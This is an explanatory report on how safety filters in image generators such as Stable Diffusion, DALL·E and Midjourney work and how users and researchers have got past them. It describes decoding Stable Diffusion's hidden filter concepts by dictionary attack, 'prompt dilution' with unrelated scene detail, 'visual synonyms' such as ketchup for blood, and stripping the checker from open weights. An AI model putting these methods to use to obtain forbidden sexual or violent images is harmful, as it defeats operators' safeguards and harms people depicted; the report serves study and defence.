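# How Deployed Image Generators' Safety Filters Have Been Bypassed

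## What image generators check, and what counts as a bypass

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description. OpenAI's DALL·E, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Midjourney brought the technique to a wide public in 2022, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can now generate pictures and edit users' photographs. The companies behind these products typically forbid sexual images of real people, any sexual image of a child, and certain graphic violence. They enforce these rules with safety filters, which automatically check the user's request, the finished picture or both. Since 2022, users, journalists and researchers have repeatedly obtained forbidden pictures from released products despite these filters. How they do so depends largely on when a filter runs and what information it uses.

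### From request to picture

Because an image model cannot work on words directly, a neural network called a text encoder first turns the user's text, or prompt, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP model for this step, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it little by little, using the embeddings to guide each step, until a picture remains.

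Not every generator works this way. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece after piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it also accepts pictures as input and transforms them, so a request may consist of a photograph plus an instruction. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

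An image generator's operator can refuse a request, reword it, inspect the picture before delivering it, or act against the user's account later.

### Checks on the request

A prompt filter is any check on the request before the model generates an image. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which refuses requests containing listed words or names. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing image generators and their filters, includes a blocklist with 440 entries for logos, 202 for political figures and only 20 for weapons and conflict. These proportions make sense because companies and politicians have names that can be listed, while a violent scene can be described in any number of ways. A blocklist matches only the letters, so it allows a forbidden scene described in unlisted words. It also refuses harmless requests that contain a listed word. For example, a list with "shot" on it would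 block a request for a shot of espresso. Refusing requests or images that the rules allow is called over-blocking. A blocklist takes almost no time to run.

A text classifier is a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It returns a score, and the operator refuses any request that scores above a chosen threshold. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters treat dialect, tested an open-source classifier with a threshold of 0.5 alongside OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted service that returns separate scores for many categories of harm. A classifier can use context, so it is more likely to allow the espresso request, and it adds little delay compared with the time needed to generate an image.

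But a classifier of this kind still relies on the prompt's wording, which is an imperfect guide to the picture. While preparing DALL·E 3, OpenAI labelled training pictures as safe or unsafe according to whether a text-moderation service had flagged their prompts, then found that flagged prompts could produce safe pictures. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) also records the reverse error, in which harmless words led to pictures that OpenAI wanted to block.

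In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords or refuses the request before the image model receives it. ChatGPT did this for DALL·E 3, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. A request for LeBron James as a jockey became a request for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. This is gentler than a refusal because the user still gets a picture, but the rewriter cannot see the picture to check that the famous face is gone. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures even when the prompt did not name them.

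Rewriting a prompt can change what the user meant. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. Rewriting also takes time, because a language model must write the new prompt before image generation can begin. OpenAI tried a second rewriting pass, which raised its internal score for how well prompts described people from 64.0 to between 75 and 77, but launched without it, citing latency among other trade-offs.

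### Embeddings, CLIP and cosine similarity

Another kind of filter compares meanings using embeddings, which place texts or pictures with similar meanings close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, puts texts and pictures in the same embedding space, so a photograph can be compared directly with a sentence. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures paired with text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other pictures' captions, with closeness measured by cosine similarity.

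Cosine similarity treats each embedding as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For embeddings *a* and *b* the formula is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

In an invented example, a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding (4, 3, 0), the caption "a puppy by the sea" has (3, 4, 0), and the caption "a tax form" has (0, 0, 5). All three arrows have length 5. For the photograph and the puppy caption, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and dividing by the product of the two lengths, 25, gives a similarity of 0.96. For the photograph and the tax form caption, every product is zero, so the similarity is zero. The arithmetic is the same for real CLIP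 embeddings, but they have hundreds of numbers, none with a tidy meaning of its own, and real scores for a picture and its caption fall well below 0.96.

An embedding-based filter blocks text or pictures whose embeddings are too similar to that of a forbidden concept. Suppose an operator forbade dogs on beaches and set the similarity threshold at 0.90. The filter would block the photograph above. It would also wrongly block a picture of a sheep on a beach that scored 0.92, and wrongly allow a picture of a dog far out in the surf that scored 0.85. Raising the threshold above 0.92 would allow the sheep picture, but it would also let through more pictures of dogs on beaches.

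Filters built on CLIP appeal to operators partly because they are convenient. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, explains that it can sort pictures into categories given only the categories' names, so an operator can add a prohibition without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. These filters differ in what they compare. LatentGuard, one of the filters in *Not Safe for All*, compares a prompt with a set of harmful concepts. Q16, which *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested, compares a picture with two learned embeddings, one for risky content and one for harmless content, and classifies the picture by whichever is more similar. Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocks pictures that are too close to any of 17 concepts, according to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024).

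The comparison itself is quick, but it measures only how close an image is to the listed concepts, so forbidden content that resembles none of them passes. A single embedding also summarises the whole picture, so a small detail may barely change it.

### Checks on the picture and on the account

An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. It works on what the model drew, so clever or accidental wording in the prompt makes no difference at this stage. However, the picture alone rarely shows whether the person in it is real or agreed to appear. For edits of photographs, OpenAI therefore examines the uploaded picture and the instruction together, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A multimodal model (one that handles text and pictures), which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, judges requests and pictures against the company's policy.

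DALL·E 3's output filter for sexual content combined CLIP's image encoder with a small scoring model. Its first version caught 1.6% of 64 difficult test pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. OpenAI cleaned the training data, added pictures with an offensive patch pasted into a harmless scene, and had the filter examine three overlapping crops of each picture instead of one. After these changes, the filter caught 78.1% of the same test pictures.

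An output filter can block an image only after the operator has spent the compute to generate it and the user has waited for it. When the filter flagged an image, DALL·E 3 could send the prompt back to the image model with an instruction to avoid sexual content, which meant generating a second image.

The last check is account enforcement, in which human or automated reviewers look at what a user has done over time and suspend or ban the account. OpenAI describes such a process for biological misuse and says it suspends accounts in some cases where it detects a continuing pattern. Its 2025 rules were stricter for uploads that matched known child sexual abuse material, requiring OpenAI to reject the file, report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and ban the account. Later review can pick up a pattern that no single request reveals, and it doesn't make users wait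 longer for their images. But it cannot recall a picture that the user has already saved, and an innocent user who is banned by mistake loses the whole account.

Most operators combine several of these checks. OpenAI tested the launch version of DALL·E 3 on 500 prompts from its trial users, chosen because they were likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, and the image system, including its output filter, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

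### Who controls the checks

All this assumes a hosted service, where the image model runs on the operator's computers and the user receives only the result. The operator controls every check and can lengthen a blocklist or lower a threshold for all users overnight. Users can't change the filters, so anyone who wants a forbidden picture has to get it past them.

Open-weights models are different because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model on their own machine. Users control the software that runs the model, so they can remove any filter that comes with it. Safeguards built into the model itself are harder to remove. For instance, if the developer kept explicit pictures out of the training data, the effect remains in the published weights. A company may also offer an open-weights model as a hosted service, in which case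 that company decides which checks apply.

### Four things that reports run together

In this report, a bypass is a case in which a product delivers a picture that its own rules forbid and its filters were meant to stop. A disturbing picture that the rules allow is not a bypass, though news stories often describe any disturbing AI picture as proof that someone got around the filters. The user's intent does not matter, so it is still a bypass if a released product draws a forbidden public figure for a user who never asked for one.

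A coverage gap is harmful content that nobody built the filter to detect. If a nudity filter passes a picture of a bloody corpse, it has worked as designed, and a better nudity filter would not help. Outsiders cannot always tell a gap from a bypass, because operators rarely publish their blocklists or the concepts their filters compare against.

Deleting the safety checker from an open-weights model switches the filter off. The resulting pictures are evidence about the decision to publish the weights, not about how well the checker worked. Some hosted services let users loosen the filter without removing it. OpenAI's API lets developers set moderation to "low", although one developer complained in *API Issue*, a post on the company's developer forum, that the API still refused requests that ChatGPT accepted.

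An image is not a bypass if the operator chose to allow its content. OpenAI's DALL·E models had safeguards meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 the company ended its blanket block on images of adult public figures, let them opt out, and kept its prohibitions on erotic and certain other material. A harmless portrait of a serving president was therefore a bypass in DALL·E 3 in 2023 but an ordinary result in ChatGPT two years later. OpenAI's head of model behaviour defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. People may reasonably think the new rule is too loose, but that is an objection to the policy, which better filters would not resolve.

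### Recall and over-blocking

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of forbidden pictures it catches, and the over-blocking rate is the share of allowed requests or pictures it refuses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests would produce a forbidden picture. A filter that stops 90 of those 100 has a recall of 90%. If it also refuses 45 of the other 900, its over-blocking rate is 5%.

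At these rates, most refusals are mistakes when forbidden requests are rare. If a million requests arrive in a day and one in a thousand is forbidden, the same filter stops 900 forbidden pictures, misses 100, and refuses 49,950 permitted requests. About 98% of its refusals are then mistakes. This gives the operator a strong reason to loosen the filter, but each loosening lets more forbidden pictures through.

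Better training can reduce over-blocking with little loss of recall. On one of its test sets, OpenAI cut the over-blocking rate of DALL·E 3's output filter from 22.3% to 10.4%, while recall fell from 88.9% to 88.1%. Adding another layer usually involves a larger trade-off. With prompt and output checks alone, the 2025 generator in ChatGPT avoided a forbidden result in 95.5% of test conversations based on the work of outside testers, and wrongly refused 5.9% of allowed requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the figures were 97.1% and 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the extra layer made very little difference to either figure, with wrongful refusals rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

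The 95.5% and 97.1% are the shares of conversations that ended without a forbidden picture, including those in which the model never drew one, so they are not recall. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives both measures for a single test, in which 99.1% of results were safe and recall was 96.1%.

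## 2022: The Stable Diffusion safety checker decoded

In the summer of 2022, DALL·E and Midjourney ran only on their operators' computers, so outsiders could test the filters by making requests but could not read the code. On 22 August, Stability AI instead published Stable Diffusion's weights for anyone to download, together with a filter called the safety checker. "They released the whole thing," Willison (2022) wrote a week later in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

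Anyone could read the checker's code, but not the list of things it blocked, because the developers had published that list only as embeddings. By October 2022, Rando, Paleka and colleagues had turned almost all of the embeddings back into words (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*). They found that the checker looked only for sexual content and often missed it.

### A late addition

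On 10 August 2022, Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers, and it opened the model to everyone on 22 August. According to Rando and colleagues, the version for researchers had no safety filter until three days before the public release.

Copies of the model were already circulating by then. A TechCrunch report of 24 August, quoted in Mind Matters (2022), described the model's early leak on the message board 4chan and several threads there devoted to generated pornography, including nude pictures of celebrities. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classifies the episode as intentional human misuse after deployment. The episode is weak evidence about the safety checker because the leaked copies may not have included it.

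Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, says that the software package includes a "Safety Classifier" by default. Its stated purpose was to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user", and users could easily adjust its settings. The announcement describes a convenience for people who don't want to see explicit pictures by accident, but users and journalists soon judged the checker as if it were meant to stop people who do want them.

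### How the checker decides

The checker is an output filter. It runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. It then calculates the cosine similarity between that embedding and the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. The developers made the concept embeddings by putting a word or short phrase for each concept through CLIP's text encoder. Each concept has its own similarity threshold, and the checker blocks any picture that exceeds at least one of them.

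Three further embeddings represent "special care" concepts, all describing children. A match with any of them lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the checker slightly stricter about sexual content when a child seems to be present. The match alone does not block the picture, so an ordinary portrait of a child can pass.

As a formula, let *v* be the picture's embedding, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇ the forbidden concepts, and *t*₁ to *t*₁₇ their thresholds. The checker blocks the picture if

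cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ − *δ* for at least one *i* from 1 to 17.

Let *s*₁ to *s*₃ be the special care concepts and *u*₁ to *u*₃ their thresholds. Then

*δ* = 0.01 if cos(*v*, *s*ⱼ) > *u*ⱼ for at least one *j* from 1 to 3, and *δ* = 0 otherwise.

The appendix in which Rando and colleagues set out the algorithm step by step has the two values of *δ* the wrong way round, so that a special care match would relax the checker. The main text of their paper describes the tightening correctly, and a published copy of the code, Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py*, confirms it. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and maintains Diffusers, the software library through which many people ran Stable Diffusion.)

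In an invented example, a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to one forbidden concept, whose threshold is 0.20, and scores far below the thresholds for the other 16. The checker allows it. If the picture also matches a special care concept, the threshold falls to 0.19 and the checker blocks it.

The developers chose the thresholds for the forbidden concepts by hand, at values from 0.18 to 0.22. CLIP also gives low scores to pictures paired with their own captions. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.25 between harmless captions and the pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from them. If that figure is typical, an image that matches a forbidden concept well has to score only 0.06 lower to pass a threshold of 0.19, or 0.07 lower with the special care adjustment.

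When the checker blocks a picture, the user receives a black image and a message suggesting another try with a different prompt or random starting point. The message does not identify which concept matched.

### How the researchers recovered the hidden concepts

An embedding is a row of numbers that looks meaningless, and no simple formula turns it back into the phrase it came from. Rando and colleagues compare it to a hash, the scrambled form in which a well-run website stores passwords. A thief who steals the hashes cannot unscramble them, but can scramble a long list of likely passwords in the same way and look for matches. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, and it succeeds whenever people choose passwords that appear in a dictionary.

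The checker's concepts were vulnerable to the same method. Its text encoder was OpenAI's CLIP, which anyone could download, and its entries were ordinary words and short phrases. A list of 10,000 common words yields only 10,000 single-word guesses, but 10 to the power of 80 strings of 20 words, far too many to try. The developers could not have used long random strings for protection, because a concept has to describe something plainly for pictures of that thing to match it.

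CLIP also made the search easier than a real hash would have. It gives similar texts similar embeddings, so a wrong guess with a high score shows that the right answer is close. A good hash function gives completely different results for similar inputs, so a near miss scores no better than a random guess. The calculation took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent.

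The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts exactly and made close guesses for the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three "special care" concepts exactly and came close on the third.

After the researchers first released the paper, someone told them that the list had been public all along. It was in an online repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that assembled the dataset Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from. No other page linked to the repository, and the developers had not mentioned it when a user asked them what the hidden concepts were. The list confirmed the 15 exact matches and corrected the remaining guesses. Even a guess with a similarity of 0.93 had missed a distinction that matters for assessing the filter, because it referred to people in general while the actual entry referred specifically to children.

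A developer who wanted to keep such a list secret could train the forbidden embeddings on example pictures, much as Q16 learns its two embeddings for risky and harmless content. These embeddings need not correspond to any phrase, so trying every word in a dictionary may not reveal them. But the developer would also find it harder to say what the filter blocks.

### Sexual content and nothing else

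All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, which explained why the checker had never blocked violence or gore in the researchers' tests, even when the victim was a child. It also allowed other disturbing scenes of suffering. It did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time.

These were coverage gaps. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) quotes the documentation published with the model, which lists "egregious violence and gore" and impersonating people without their consent among its misuses. The developers therefore had a written rule against gore but no check for it.

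The distinction between gaps and bypasses matters when interpreting later measurements of the checker. *Adversarial Nibbler*, for example, found that it flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. Some of the missed pictures were sexual ones that it should have caught. Others showed violence or harmful stereotypes, which it could not have detected at any threshold setting. The figure fairly describes how much protection a product would get from this checker alone, but it does not measure recall for the content the developers meant to block.

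Other filters of the period had similar limits. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the checker, four other conventional image classifiers, and three classifiers built on general models that can read both pictures and text. It used about 10,000 pictures, sorted into 11 categories of harm from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. Most of the conventional classifiers covered only a few categories. The general models covered more because an operator can give them a written definition of what to look for. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best overall but still missed some hateful symbols, such as neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

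Qu and colleagues also found that the classifiers' performance varied widely between categories. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pictures and false alarms, was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. This fits the way an embedding comparison works, since nudity is usually recognisable by its appearance, whereas a picture may count as harassment because of who is in it or what a small symbol means.

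### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

The checker also blocked pictures with nothing sexual in them. Boykis got a black image when she asked for dolphins, and could not find out why. Her best explanation was that the picture's embedding was too close to one of the 17 concepts, but the checker blocks every picture for that reason, so this doesn't explain what in this picture triggered it.

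Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a harmless picture of Donald Trump in a swimsuit 15 times, each from a different random starting point. The checker blocked 8 of the results. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, it blocked none. It blocked all 8 Trump pictures for being too similar to the same concept, a broad label for adult material. The most likely cause is an association that CLIP learned from captions on the internet, although the researchers did not trace it.

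One prompt and 15 pictures are too few to estimate an over-blocking rate, and the researchers say they did not search exhaustively. But the experiment does show that such a filter can treat people differently for reasons its developers never chose. The bias came from the geometry of the embeddings, and reading the full list of concepts would not have revealed it. By contrast, a blocklist that refused a politician's name would contain that name. The checker also blocked some abstract images in which most people would see no body.

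Some evidence suggests a broader pattern. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), a study of demographic bias, found that women accounted for 35% of the annotated images but 52% of the checker's unsafe labels. People with lighter skin were also overrepresented among them. These shares do not show how many of the labels were mistakes. If the model itself sexualises women more often than men, even an accurate checker would flag more pictures of women.

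The checker blocks a picture if any one concept matches, which makes false alarms more likely. If each of the 17 comparisons wrongly matched one harmless picture in 200, and the errors were independent, the checker would block about 8% of harmless pictures. The real concepts overlap heavily, so their errors tend to fall on the same pictures and the total would be lower, but adding a concept can never reduce the number of false alarms.

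*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a study of how to steer the model away from inappropriate pictures, did not use the checker for measurement because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and for keeping potentially inappropriate pictures off their screens. A user who sees an unnecessary black square can try again, but a researcher who counts it as a harmful picture gets the wrong result.

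### Why harmless detail weakens the match

Besides the content it was never built to detect, the checker missed some of the sexual content it was meant to stop. Direct requests usually produced a black image, but Rando and colleagues found that explicit pictures often got through when a request also described many unrelated details of the setting, an effect they called prompt dilution. In one of their examples, this happened about half the time.

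Dilution works because the safety checker uses one embedding for the whole picture. Each addition to the scene moves that embedding a little further from the forbidden concept, even though the forbidden part is as explicit as before.

A schematic calculation makes this clearer. Let the forbidden concept point along one direction, (1, 0), and let everything unrelated point along another, (0, 1). A picture that contains equal parts of the two has the embedding (1, 1), which has a length of √2, or about 1.41. Its similarity to the forbidden concept is 1 ÷ 1.41, or 0.71. A picture with one part of the forbidden direction to two parts of the unrelated one has the embedding (1, 2), with a length of √5, or about 2.24, and its similarity is only 0.45. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would catch the picture with equal parts and miss the other. In general, one part forbidden to *k* parts unrelated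 gives a similarity of

1 ÷ √(1 + *k*²).

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the "parts" in this calculation do not correspond to areas of the picture. The actual thresholds are also far lower than 0.6. Because an ordinary match scores only about 0.25, a small drop in similarity can put a picture below the threshold.

In the schematic example, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch both pictures. But a threshold low enough to catch explicit content in crowded pictures would also wrongly flag more harmless pictures with simple scenes, such as a beach or a classical statue.

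Rando and colleagues suggested dividing the picture into components and checking each one separately. If a crop includes the forbidden content but less of its surroundings, the ratio between the two returns to roughly one to one and the similarity rises again. OpenAI did something similar with DALL·E 3, whose output filter examined three overlapping crops. The researchers also suggested training CLIP to give explicit content more weight in its embeddings and adding a check on the prompt, as OpenAI had done for DALL·E.

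### Whether a filter's contents should be secret

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. The model's documentation says they are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". natolambert proposed this wording in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, and another contributor accepted it. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings before publication, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to spare users from reading a list of explicit terms.

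The attempt to prevent reverse-engineering had failed within about six weeks of the release. Protecting readers is a more reasonable aim, and the researchers called it a valid point, but it doesn't require keeping the filter's scope secret. The developers could have said that the checker looks for nudity and sexual acts but not violence, without printing any of the terms. A user commenting on natolambert's proposal asked for at least "broad hints" of what the filter detects besides nudity. A contributor passed the question to two colleagues, and the discussion ends there.

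Rando and colleagues objected mainly on behalf of developers who build products with the model. A developer who put Stable Diffusion into a children's app could see that it came with a safety filter and might assume that the filter blocked gore. The documentation would not have corrected this mistake or prompted the developer to add a stronger filter. The researchers also warned that hidden concepts could be used for censorship. Someone who redistributed the software could replace a sexual concept with a political one, and users would see only a row of numbers in its place.

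Their broader argument draws on a long-standing principle of computer security that a system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. They recommended that developers publish how their filters work, keep a public record of known failures, and give outsiders a contact for reporting new ones. They also applied this criticism to closed products, because OpenAI had described DALL·E's filters in general terms without saying which concepts it blocked.

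The principle does not carry over perfectly to similarity filters. A well-designed lock stays secure after its plans become public because the key is still secret, but a similarity filter has no key, so anyone who knows its concepts and thresholds can test pictures against it in private until one passes. Secrecy therefore gives the operator of a hosted service some protection, since outsiders must send each trial to the operator's computers, where the operator can notice a pattern and close the account.

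That advantage did not exist with Stable Diffusion, because everyone who downloaded the model had the whole checker and could test pictures against it without limit, even if they didn't know what the 17 rows of numbers meant. Hiding the words hardly slowed anyone who wanted to evade the checker, and it left honest developers uninformed.

The documentation has improved only a little since September 2022, when the checker had no model card, the short document in which developers usually describe a model's purpose and limits. It now has one, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, published under the name of CompVis, the university research group that helped create Stable Diffusion. The card says that the checker can identify explicit images and derives from CLIP. Several other sections, including the model description, contain only the words "More information needed".

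### What a removable checker can do

Many users did not need to evade the checker because they could run the model without it. The checker is separate software that runs after the model has generated an image, and the model's weights work equally well on their own. Boykis noted that people who downloaded the model to use on their own computers got no safety filter, while those who used it through Hugging Face's library got one. TechCrunch had reported within two days of the public release that users could disable the checker.

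Pictures made in this way are not bypasses, but they show the limits of an output filter on a model with open weights. The filter can protect people from pictures they did not want and give companies that host the model a starting point, but it cannot stop a determined user with a suitable graphics card. Stability AI relied on a licence for that, although a licence can only forbid misuse, not prevent it. The licence must accompany every copy of the model and makes users responsible for using it ethically and legally.

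Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from training data would probably prevent unsafe uses much more effectively than any output filter. Stability AI removed nude images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, and some users protested. According to The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, a moderator of a community that made erotic pictures with the model argued that an artist's brush does not refuse to draw anything. Mostaque replied that users could train the model further on such pictures. He added that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model that had learned from both explicit content and images of children.

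In his reply, he also concedes the approach's main weakness, which is that anyone who can retrain the model can put back what the developer took out. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) compared several open models on requests for harmful pictures and found that, on average, more than half of the results were harmful. The models from Hugging Face produced fewer harmful pictures than those from Civitai, where users share their own modified versions. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model in the comparison, did best, with 55% of its pictures rated safe. Epic Realism did worst, with 18%.

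Later measurements only partly support the researchers' confidence in training data. Zhang and colleagues compared defences on four collections of prompts meant to produce nudity, using another program to count the exposed body parts in the results. Compared with the unprotected version 1.4, the old safety checker reduced that count by 71% to 75%, while version 2.1, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, reduced it by 48% to 66%. The checker was more effective, but only while it was switched on, whereas the filtered training data still had an effect for everyone who ran the model as published.

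Developers can also retrain a finished model to forget a concept. The online overview *safety checker* recommends this over filters for open models, because users can easily remove a filter, but cautions that retraining leaves the ability in the model and only makes it harder to reach. Retraining can also damage other images, since a model uses what it learned about skin for both explicit pictures and ordinary portraits. The forgetting may also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues mention a model trained to forget churches that left out the steeples but still drew the rest of the building.

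### Repairs to the single comparison

In a 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues try to fix the central weakness of the 2022 design, that a single similarity to a single concept decides the result. A small trained network first adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding so that harmful and harmless requests lie further apart. The system then finds the 11 most similar harmful examples and the 11 most similar harmless ones in a stored collection. A second small network weighs how close the request is to each group and produces a score between 0 and 1, with a low score meaning the request is probably harmful.

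The advantage is clearest for requests that share a word with something explicit. The researchers describe an odd but innocent request about a woman's hair, whose nearest neighbour in the collection was an explicit phrase because both used the same verb. A comparison with that neighbour alone would have blocked the request, but the score based on both groups allowed it. Using many more neighbours made the results worse again, because the system began to include harmful examples that had little to do with the request.

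If the score is low, the system generates a provisional picture, which the user never sees, and divides it into patches. It disturbs each patch in turn and measures how far the picture's similarity to the harmful examples falls. A large fall means that the patch contributed much of the harmful content. The system then blurs the patches that contributed most, instead of returning a black image. This addresses dilution directly, because unrelated surroundings no longer make the picture more likely to pass. It also takes more computation than the 2022 check, since the system must reconstruct the picture once for every patch.

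On the four collections of prompts, this method removed 97% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts, and pictures from ordinary captions matched their captions almost as well as before. These removal rates call for caution, partly because they were measured with NudeNet, a detector that performs less well on generated pictures than on photographs, according to Qu and colleagues. For one collection, the paper reports a removal rate of 99.5% in its main comparison but 92.8% in a later test of the system's components. The old safety checker still classed 14% to 24% of the results as harmful, though some of these were probably its usual false alarms. The stored collection can include violent examples, but all the reported tests concern nudity, so they do not show whether the method closes the coverage gap that Rando and colleagues found.

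Blurring is also meant to make the filter harder to probe. A user who is testing the filter can tell from a black image that the last attempt failed, and can gradually work out where the limit lies from a series of them. A partly blurred picture reveals less, but an innocent user may receive one without learning that a filter altered it.

Many defences that followed the 2022 checker calculate one general "unsafe" direction in the embedding space and push every request away from it. *Keep It CALM* (2026) criticises this as a related simplification, because it treats very different harms as the same and can suppress harmless content nearby. Its method instead stores pairs, each containing an unsafe description and its closest harmless counterpart. An invented example is a bloody sword fight paired with a fencing lesson. When a request resembles the unsafe half of a pair, the method moves the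 request's embedding towards the harmless half and leaves the rest of its meaning in place. The paper reports strong suppression of unsafe content in tests on the same version of Stable Diffusion that Rando and colleagues examined in 2022. Both this method and Zhang and colleagues' act while the model is running, so a user with the open weights could leave either out.

*ShieldCLIP* (2026) retrains CLIP itself so that its embeddings carry less harmful meaning. Safe-CLIP, an earlier attempt of this kind, removed less than half of the exposed body parts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. *ShieldCLIP* suppresses harmful details more consistently than the methods it was compared with, and it usually preserves the main scene. Its failures tend to occur when the harmful content is the main scene, or when the image model is strongly biased toward generating it. In those cases the method often weakens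 the harmful content without removing it, because removing it would leave little of the request.

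## 2022–2023: Word lists and harmless-sounding requests

Stable Diffusion's checker examined only the finished picture. In 2022 and 2023, companies that hosted image generators relied largely on checking the request, often by refusing particular words. Users of OpenAI's, Midjourney's, Microsoft's and Meta's services found that permitted words could produce pictures the companies did not want. Several of these companies also refused harmless requests because of a single word.

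### Visual synonyms in DALL·E 2

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 to a limited group of trusted users in April 2022. Its content policy banned violent, adult and political content, and the service refused to generate a picture if its filters found a likely violation in the prompt or an uploaded image.

OpenAI described a way around its prompt filter in the system card for the preview. Users could ask for "visual synonyms", things that look like a filtered object or concept. OpenAI gave the example of ketchup for blood. An early user's account of the preview, *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, reproduces the passage. OpenAI thought that removing explicit pictures from the training data had made the model worse at answering direct requests for harmful content, but acknowledged that people could still describe what they wanted to see "and get similar results".

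Visual synonyms work because an image model reproduces appearances. A red puddle on a floor looks much the same whether the prompt calls it blood or ketchup, and viewers decide which it is from the rest of the scene. The prompt filter checks only the text, and "ketchup" is a harmless word. Adding it to a blocklist would stop the trick but would also block ordinary requests, such as a hamburger with ketchup.

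OpenAI proposed training prompt classifiers on the pictures that prompts lead to, as well as on explicit language. A developer could generate pictures from many prompts, label them, and train a classifier to predict each label from the prompt alone. The classifier might learn to treat ketchup as suspicious in a prompt that mentions a wounded soldier, but not in one that mentions a plate of chips.

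The early user also used a visual synonym for an innocent reason. DALL·E 2 refused requests that mentioned the painters Pissarro and Dicksee, or Moby Dick. The user guessed that the filter was reacting to vulgar strings of letters in the names. This fits all three refusals, though OpenAI had not published its list. Asking for "a big blue whale" instead of Moby Dick produced the picture. Because innocent users reword refused requests just as people seeking forbidden pictures do, an operator cannot treat rewording as proof of bad intent.

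By 18 May 2022, users had made over 3 million pictures with DALL·E 2. OpenAI announced improvements to its text filters in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). Academic tests found that automated rewording was effective against DALL·E 2's filters, and later timing measurements indicated that these filters included a blocklist.

In October 2023, OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 had also been vulnerable to visual synonyms. The company concluded that these synonyms exposed a weakness in filters that check the request, and that a service needed several layers of protection. It treated them as a separate problem from innocent prompts that happened to produce suggestive pictures, such as one about a picnic in a park. On a set of prompts designed to provoke such accidents, the launch version produced suggestive pictures 0.7% of the time. That rate is encouraging for ordinary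 users, but it is weak evidence about people who search for substitutes on purpose.

### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney aimed for PG-13 content. Its rules prohibited nudity, gore and other shocking content, and it enforced them partly with a list of banned words. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that the list included medical terms for the reproductive system, among them "placenta", "cervix" and "fallopian tubes". Users could still request images of other organs, such as the liver or kidney. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) adds that a user who tried a banned word could temporarily lose access.

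Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, had discovered the problem when she wanted a picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ. In April 2023, Debbie Nathan reported more banned terms, including two common contraceptives, in The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*. Midjourney generated a stethoscope for her but blocked her request for a speculum, the instrument doctors use for cervical examinations. It also blocked the word "abortion" and warned that she could lose access if she circumvented the filter. DALL·E 2 rejected her request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse.

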